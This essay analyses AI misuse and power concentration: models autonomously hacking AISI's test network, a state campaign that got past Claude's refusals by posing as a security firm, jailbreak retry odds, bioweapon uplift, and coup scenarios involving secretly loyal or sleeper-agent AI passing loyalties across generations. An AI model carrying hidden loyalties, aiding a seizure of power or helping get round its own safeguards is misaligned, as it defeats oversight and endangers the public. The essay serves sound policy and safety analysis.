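The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by letting them attack simulated computer networks. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, without human help in every run they completed. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy, which also had stronger defences.

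GPT-6.2 Astra hacked AISI's hardened test network on its own in 12 runs out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both successful models did original research to get in, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its head said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

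The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, like an attacker who already had a foothold, though the models still had no login details.

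The simulated company was also small, with no cloud services or real users. This could make it easier to attack than a real company, or harder, because users and cloud services give an attacker more ways in. Real networks can be very easy to enter. According to Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

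Zorz notes that the institute did not measure the models' uplift, which is how much more a human attacker can do with them than with the other tools available. Uplift depends on who the attacker is. A professional hacker might save a few weeks of work, while a beginner with the same unrestricted model could go from no chance of entering such a network to a good one. At $168 a run, cost would hardly be an obstacle for either.

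The best models still fail at many hacking tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These failures matter less to an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets than to one who needs to break into a particular bank's systems.

### Recorded attacks

State hackers were using AI agents well before the Zero Energy test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a campaign the company detected in September 2025, which used its coding tool to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's findings that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was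 responsible and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own. This is good evidence that AI can replace much of a hacking team's labour, but a government could have hired people to do the same work.

Criminals and states have since used Artex, a free program that uses a language model to automate most stages of an intrusion. Its developer, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, released it in the summer of 2026 and blamed others for abusing it. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert that lists Artex attacks on finance, government, energy, health care and other sectors. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system.

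The developer withdrew Artex in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. Researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to ThreatRoundup (2026). Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. People still choose the targets and supervise the work.

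The FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) differ on what attackers have gained. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the program lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stresses that attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Both could be right, because existing methods pose a new danger when more people can use them.

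That would meet the test of new actors, but there is still little evidence for it. The known users include state-backed groups and criminals, who were breaking into computers long before AI. The FBI's remark about expertise describes what Artex makes possible, and ThreatRoundup points out that the bureau doesn't say how many incidents there have been or how many of the attackers were beginners.

The number of attacks has lagged behind the technology, though that may be changing. In September 2026, software makers were issuing a record number of fixes, but observers had not yet seen a matching rise in cyberattacks. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts still saw no corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September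 in attacks that used AI. Some of these may have replaced attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out without AI, so the total could have risen by less.

### More flaws found than fixed

AI also helps defenders find weaknesses to repair. Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

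Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, a steady 1.4% share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with roughly 700 the year before. A count of flaws also doesn't show how many organisations are exposed, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands. Still, most of the newly discovered flaws have evidently been of little use to attackers so far.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, only about 4% had a recorded fix. Large projects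 can move faster. The NCSC's chief executive said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Even then, computers remain vulnerable until someone installs the patches.

If attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage may come from work that people still do better than AI. A commentary for the British defence institute RUSI suggests niche skills, operations that combine computers with physical equipment, and the use of insiders. Attackers would then be limited by something other than ordinary hacking skill, and a contact inside the target company would help them more than a slightly better model.

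### Whether safeguards hold

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals have become more reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time:

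1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so repeated attempts probably help an attacker less than this. In a long operation, the attacker also has to keep getting help from the model after the first trick has worked.

The Chinese group in Anthropic's report got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Such a lie is hard to detect because real security firms ask for the same work, and refusing all of it would hurt defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, argues that restrictive models already hamper security teams responding to attacks, and that the attackers face no such limits.

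Legitimate users have much less need for help with biological weapons, so a developer can block such requests more strictly. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and stop dangerous output. Amodei reports that they have generally withstood sophisticated attacks and add close to 5% to the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will go without classifiers to save money, since nothing requires a company to keep them.

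Attackers can also avoid the best-protected models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Safeguards on the strongest model therefore limit only the attacks that weaker, unguarded models can't carry out.

### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest example of how AI can help motivated criminals who are short of time. AI can take over the slow work of choosing victims and winning their trust, as it can in spear phishing.

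Official figures show large and growing losses but don't isolate AI's contribution. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more convincing, or people may have become less likely to report failed ones. The FBI's total for internet crime in 2024, which partly overlaps with the FTC's, was $16.6 billion. Both figures predate current AI agents and exclude unreported losses.

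A fraudster also has to collect the money without being caught, often through accounts in other people's names, and language skills help little with that. As AI makes conversations with victims cheaper, banks' ability to stop suspicious payments may become the main limit on fraud, since a payment still has to pass through an institution that can delay it.

### Biological weapons

Biology worries Amodei most because an attack with a contagious agent could kill millions. LeCun and other sceptics have held that a language model adds nothing to what a search engine provides. Amodei replies that some crucial practical knowledge was never available through search engines. He adds that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 and later models under stricter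 protections.

Published trials have found smaller effects. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan attacks on paper. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did safe laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills involved in an attack. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks.

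The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and the doubling that Amodei mentions. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show what the much stronger models of December 2026 would do.

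Even with written advice, an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. AI might make the lack of tacit knowledge less of an obstacle by helping someone recognise and correct mistakes, but it doesn't supply the materials or equipment. These obstacles are weaker than they could be. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled a request containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no American federal rule required them to screen such orders.

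He also discusses "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which natural processes might be unable to break down. In 2024, scientists estimated that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Nobody can do this today, so an attack using mirror life would need AI well above human level.

### Whether attackers would use the help

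Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI for a biological attack might not want to. The attacker could easily become infected, the method doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of patience that a disturbed person may not have. But he considers this "very flimsy protection", because the hijackers of 11 September 2001 planned at length and one person with an extremely rare motive would be enough. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he expects the danger to add up across millions of people and several years.

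A small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of a major attack were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%. But nobody knows whether the yearly chance is 1% or a thousandth of that, and history is little help because no one has had human-level AI before.

AI may also strengthen the motive to attack, which the argument treats as fixed. Several threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can accelerate violent thinking as well as planning. One said that technical information from a chatbot also gives people "a feeling of power". OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. Specialists see the people who alarmed someone, so their experience can't show how often chatbots calm people down. It is still a good reason not to assume that AI affects only ability.

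### The offence–defence balance

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for optimism on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but thought they were too relaxed about its dangers. Thompson argued that AI develops capabilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

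Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that slow adoption will protect anyone from attacks, so anyone who cites their earlier work to argue that misuse will be as gradual as automation has misread it. A company has to build AI into products, reorganise its work and deal with regulations before it gets much benefit, but an attacker can skip these steps.

Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on the history of computer security. For years, fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have been better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Attackers could have gained most from fuzzers, but they became mainly defensive tools. The organisations that defend software paid for much of the development of fuzzers and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. Computer worms caused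 billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The comparison with fuzzers is useful but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds a fault. A skilled person then has to work out how to exploit it and what to do once inside, and people with those skills were scarce throughout the period in which defenders came out ahead. The models that broke into Zero Energy did all of these steps themselves. Defenders still have the advantage of seeing their own systems from the inside, but they can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled people to limit attacks.

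### The case against restricting access

Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary restrictions partly on principle. They regard a measure as more extraordinary if it tries to prevent harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Limits on releasing AI models would burden companies and honest users to stop a small number of criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification for it, especially where less restrictive measures are available.

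They also doubt that restrictions would work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent barrier, because its main techniques are common knowledge and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight models, access to commercial ones and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo these controls.

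The United States has tried similar controls before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a draft bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed was much narrower. The government also restricted the export of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

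Encryption is a favourable precedent for Kapoor and Narayanan's case because it mostly protects people. A model that can both attack and defend is harder to judge. The spread of Artex after its developer withdrew it supports their case better, since it shows how little a late restriction can achieve. It is weaker evidence about restrictions imposed before release, and they acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

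Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm. For computers, this means rewarding people who report flaws, improving patching and providing AI-assisted testing to organisations that can't afford it. For biology, they propose screening orders for genetic material, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI, and they don't depend on every developer in the world obeying a rule.

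Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done little to build resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is poor at all three. By contrast, a president can act alone against a few AI companies. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that industry programmes such as Project Glasswing aren't enough to protect them.

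### Defence that comes too late

The most important reply is that even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, it protects only those who have the defence before the attack. Defenders can become safer on average while the weakest become less safe.

Suppose that a software maker publishes a repair for a flaw, and that attackers need 30 days to study it and build an attack. A bank installs the repair after 10 days and a hospital after 60. Each is exposed for as long as an attack exists and the repair is missing:

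days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until the attack is ready (or zero, if that is negative)

| | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 30 |
| AI lets attackers finish in 1 day | 9 | 59 |
| AI also lets the bank install the repair in 1 day | 0 | 59 |

With these invented figures, the bank ends up as safe as before, while the hospital's exposure nearly doubles. The hospital is short of staff and money and can't easily shut down its equipment for repairs, so better AI wouldn't help it much.

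In September, Alexander Martin reported a broader explanation for why defenders are slower, from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC. An attacker's program can easily check whether it has succeeded, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon therefore expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* gives a more hopeful view of the longer term, and describes how AI could strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response.

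The NCSC also says that good ordinary security can prevent nearly everything it has seen AI-assisted attackers do. This supports the case for resilience, since nobody has to invent a new defence. But many organisations have had this advice for years without following it. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Their old systems were tolerable partly because few skilled attackers had time for a small council or a school. Attackers' limited time will no longer protect these organisations once an AI agent can search all of them with little effort.

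Timing is an even bigger problem in biology. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment need fast, large-scale coordination. He therefore puts more weight on preventing attacks and expects less from defence, though he supports faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals on screening and materials would also take effect before an attack, so the two sides disagree less about biology than their general positions suggest.

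Restriction and resilience can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restricting access gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the capability. By the same reasoning, those months give defenders some useful time to prepare. In the example, a six-month delay before attackers get the new AI would let the hospital replace its most vulnerable systems, if someone pays for the work.

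## Power concentration: what changes when rulers need fewer people

A president who wants to stay in office illegally already has generals, lawyers and programmers on the state's payroll, but still has to get them to obey. The argument that human-level AI would change the nature of power concentration therefore depends much more on its willingness to follow such orders than on its skill.

Even dictators need other people's help. Soldiers have to fire on crowds, officials have to draw up lists of people to arrest, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of their commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

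This dependence helps spread power, though far from equally. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns even 1% of the world's income.

### How a plot holds together

As with the ten-stage plot in the earlier example, each extra helper is another possible leak. If each of n people independently has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking:

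chance that the plot stays intact = 0.95ⁿ

If each person in a plot independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot of 100 people stays secret about 0.6% of the time, one of 10 about 60%, and one of 3 about 86%. A plotter who can replace 97 of 100 people with obedient software therefore goes from almost certain exposure to a good chance of staying secret.

People's decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is a coordination problem. Most soldiers want above all to avoid a civil war inside their own army, so each wants to be on the side the others will join. The plotters win if they can make everyone believe they have already won, so they hurry to take over the radio station. This also helps explain how a few battalions have sometimes seized a country.

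Replacing people with machines helps plotters much less when people's willingness to join a coup depends on shared expectations of whether it will succeed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone expects the coup to succeed and goes along with it, and a 10% chance that everyone expects it to fail, in which case each person independently has a 50% chance of refusing. Each person still refuses 5% of the time on average. But the chance that nobody refuses is about 90% in a plot of 100 and about 91% in a plot of 3, so replacing 97 people with machines gains the plotters almost nothing.

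Each calculation fits a different stage of a coup. During the weeks of preparation, one officer who talks to the police can ruin the plot, whatever the others think, so it helps to have fewer people. Once tanks are in the streets, the plot is no longer secret, and the outcome depends more on what everyone expects.

AI might also change soldiers' expectations about who would win a power struggle. If a tenth of an army consisted of machines certain to obey the president, the human soldiers would have to take that into account. An army could therefore become easier to turn against the constitution long before machines made up most of it.

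### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize a state. They think that heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects are the most likely to lead such a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They identify three dangers.

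One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, since lawmakers and the press would want military and government AI to follow the law. But a head of state is often commander-in-chief and has a respectable reason to demand that military systems obey. If engineers in a crisis trained robot soldiers to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority, the robots would carry out an illegal order in some situations. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, and later the allies who helped in the coup.

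AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. For example, the head of an AI company could replace most of the research staff with AI that obeys only that person, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal too. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army would buy systems designed by one of them. In the laboratory, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a chosen signal appears. A loyalty that survives several generations and a military inspection would be much harder to create.

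The last danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves, citing security, and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade voters or break into computers. Each danger makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers, for example, could hide a loyalty that no outside inspector had the skill to find.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

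- A leader gives an illegal order to machines whose command structure puts that leader first.
- Someone outside the chain of command activates a hidden loyalty.
- A group with far better hacking ability than anyone else takes over some of the army's machines and disables the rest.
- A company or official secretly builds a new robot force, with no human workers to report it.

Only the secret force would work if the regular army had no autonomous weapons. It would also require the most advanced technology, because AI would have to invent weapons in months and robots would have to manufacture them.

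AI could also assist older methods of seizing power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and many elected leaders have weakened courts and electoral commissions without a coup. A president could replace an electoral commission's staff with loyal AI, or use cheap AI labour to enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Plotters could also hack the AI adviser that most officers relied on and have it tell them all that the coup already had the army's support, creating the expectation that Singh thinks decides coups.

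### Five to fifty billion workers

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project might command the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers, more than everyone who now has a job. The calculation divides the computing power a company could afford by the amount each copy of the AI needs, which Forethought assumes is the same as a human brain. It then adjusts for working hours, because a machine can work all 8,760 hours in a year and the average American works about 1,800:

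worker-equivalents = (total computing power ÷ computing power per copy) × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

One to 10 billion copies, each counting as nearly five people, would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The number of copies depends on how much computation a brain does, which nobody knows. Forethought uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the headline figure holds only for the lower part of that range. At 10¹⁷, the same computers could run about a million copies, equal to 5 million workers. A footnote in the report does give the full range, from 5 million to 50 billion.

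Even 5 million would be a large number for one person to command in secret, given that the whole world has about 20 million full-time-equivalent workers in research and development. The weaker assumption is that each copy can do everything a human expert can. Today's agents still fail at many jobs that take a professional a few hours, and a billion copies of the same model are likely to fail at the same ones. The estimate also counts only mental work. Forethought cites a rough calculation that humanoid robots, which could do physical work, cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production, but they would first have to become far more capable.

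### What remains at human level

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say their argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Only part of that argument still works if AI just matches a skilled professional.

| Danger | With AI that matches a skilled professional | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI in government offices | Mostly remains | Courts and officials who can block the change |
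| Loyal AI soldiers | Remains if robots can do a soldier's work | Physical skill, production and military caution |
| Hidden loyalties | Partly remains | Inspectors with equally good AI |
| Exclusive access to better weapons and strategy | Mostly disappears | Rivals can employ people who are just as good |
| A private army built in secret | Partly remains | Factories, materials and slow development |

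Replacing loyal office staff is the danger that depends least on AI being exceptionally capable. Censors and tax inspectors need only ordinary competence, so AI with that level of competence could replace them. Surveillance is the clearest case, because the supply of labour limits it and AI that can understand a conversation would remove that limit. Suppose the people of a country make 100 million phone calls a day, each lasting five minutes. The state would need about a million people working eight hours a day to listen to every call. If AI listened instead and passed on one call in 10,000, about a hundred people could check those calls.

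A ruler who knows who the opponents are still needs police to arrest them, but can watch the police too. If fear of discovery cut each helper's chance of refusing or leaking from 5% to 1%, the chance that nobody in a plot of 100 people would refuse or leak would rise from 0.6% to about 37%, again assuming that they decide independently. Human-level AI could therefore weaken refusal as a check on rulers even if it replaced no soldiers.

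Exclusive access gives a much smaller advantage when AI is only at human level. A president with a million competent AI lawyers could examine every loophole in the constitution, but the opposition could hire lawyers of the same quality and would need only one good argument in court. Hacking may be an exception. The strongest models can already break into a hardened test network without help, so whoever had such a model before the army's defenders did might gain a real advantage for a while. That advantage would be enough for a coup only if the army had machines worth taking over.

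### Surveillance, government and armed forces so far

The best evidence on surveillance comes from China and predates current AI agents. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared local governments and found that unrest led them to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. AI helped the existing police but did not make them unnecessary.

Using commercial AI can even give a government another witness, because the company providing it can see how it is used. OpenAI saw some of the Chinese campaign against critics this way when the campaign's staff used ChatGPT. A government can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model itself.

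The danger Forethought describes in civilian government begins with existing law. States often have powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, such as the power to check every tax return. AI could make full enforcement affordable, which would be welcome if officials applied it to everyone. But the same systems would let a president investigate only opponents, with fewer employees in a position to notice the pattern. So far, there is little evidence that any elected government has used AI this way on a large scale.

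Armed forces have automated parts of fighting. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. American policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is open to interpretation. According to Forethought, military AI systems are designed to follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators are removed and the systems aren't redesigned, nobody will be left to refuse an illegal order.

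The company that supplies the AI might refuse instead. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public dispute. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute a "warning shot". The dispute shows that a supplier can act as a check, but the check would be weak because a government needs only one capable supplier to agree, whereas it needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and each of them can refuse.

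Software has taken over far more of the work of surveillance than of arresting and shooting people. No army has yet replaced its infantry with machines, and the soldiers sent to the South Korean parliament were human.

### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need an audience. If AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role, institutions would need people less and have less reason to treat them well.

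The change could happen through many sensible decisions. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because it drafts them better and faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who adopt AI. They also think the obvious remedies would weaken one another. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

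Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. If a government got 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a strike by half the workforce would cost it about 40% of its income. If those taxes supplied only 20%, the same strike would cost it about 10%, and the government could wait for the strikers to give up. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to become less accountable to their citizens.

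The comparison with oil supports a weaker conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work in any rich country, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. People can evidently keep their legal rights after they stop being economically useful. But workers also have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to grow old, and human officials still count the votes. No government has yet been able to do without almost everyone's labour, so we don't know whether elections would still constrain one that could.

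People could gradually lose influence without anyone taking charge. If all human decision-makers must follow their AI systems' advice to stay competitive, even the richest may have little real choice. That would be a disaster, but not power concentration, which requires a small group to gain control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a case in between. Elections continue, people are getting richer, and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe.

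*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions to AI is not itself a permanent loss of power. People may keep the right to overrule a system, replace it or change the rules. The loss becomes permanent only if they have no realistic way left to reverse the arrangement. That condition is hard to meet, and it is the weakest point in the argument for gradual disempowerment, because a slow process gives people many chances to notice and object. A coup gives them few such chances, but it requires someone to plan it.

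The gradual route requires only that AI be cheaper or better than people at most jobs, not that it be superhuman. But AI would have to spread through nearly the whole economy, so this route would probably take longer than a seizure of power by someone who already controls an army.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capable AI is not necessarily powerful, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their ancestors, though their brains are much the same, because they have better technology and institutions. Likewise, a very capable AI system can have little power if people limit what it may do. They therefore want policy to focus much more on how much power people give AI than on how capable it becomes.

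Their distinction is right, and it suggests that a safeguard could work at the point where somebody connects an AI to weapons. Until then, an AI that can plan a battle is no use to a plotter. But the argument is mainly about AI that might escape human control, where the people deciding what to allow have good reason to be careful. A ruler who wants to seize power has reason to allow more. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a definition that fits this problem better, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A ruler gains this kind of power by giving obedient machines more authority to act.

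In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and the office gives him its authority.

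Patel adds that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel accepts that an AI could be made to seek power, but he doubts that training AI to write better code brings it much closer to having a politician's skills. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways.

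This objection is strong against stories in which a single brilliant machine outwits the world, but much weaker against the coup report, whose plotters mostly hold high office already. Patel's account of power even helps explain the danger. If rulers are powerful because many people cooperate with them, and people cooperate only with rulers they trust or fear, then AI workers, which would cooperate without either, are a new source of power. Machines can't supply legitimacy, so a ruler without it would have to rely on force, and whether force is enough depends on how many people the ruler still needs.

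A reader replied to Patel that human plans need different people for technical knowledge, social skill and leadership, and that whoever can bring them together gains power. An AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies could work towards the same goal. This answers Patel's claim about skills but not his claim about position, because nobody has to obey a clever program, however many copies of it there are.

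AI could gain a position of power, however, if people came to depend on it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that societies will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find software flaws before attackers do. Auditors may come to need it to counter automated fraud, and police may need it to counter drones. Cotra expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. The company supplying the AI would then be hard to refuse, even though nobody had elected it. Several companies now have models of similar strength, which limits how far a government has to depend on any one of them.

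If automated companies outcompete everyone else, as Patel expects, power could still end up with the few people who own them. His argument gives reason to think a takeover by a lone genius is less likely, but it barely addresses the gradual concentration of power.

### What the experts estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay linked to Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed recent forecast. It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people gain control at about 12%.

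Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This fits Patel's view that position matters more than intelligence.

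nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that itself uses gut estimates, with wide ranges. They are most useful for comparing routes. They don't measure the danger from human-level AI, because superintelligence is one of the conditions.

Others think such AI could arrive soon. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gives a perhaps 50% chance that within five years there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI's abilities grow extremely fast. He also co-wrote the coup report, so the two sources are not independent.

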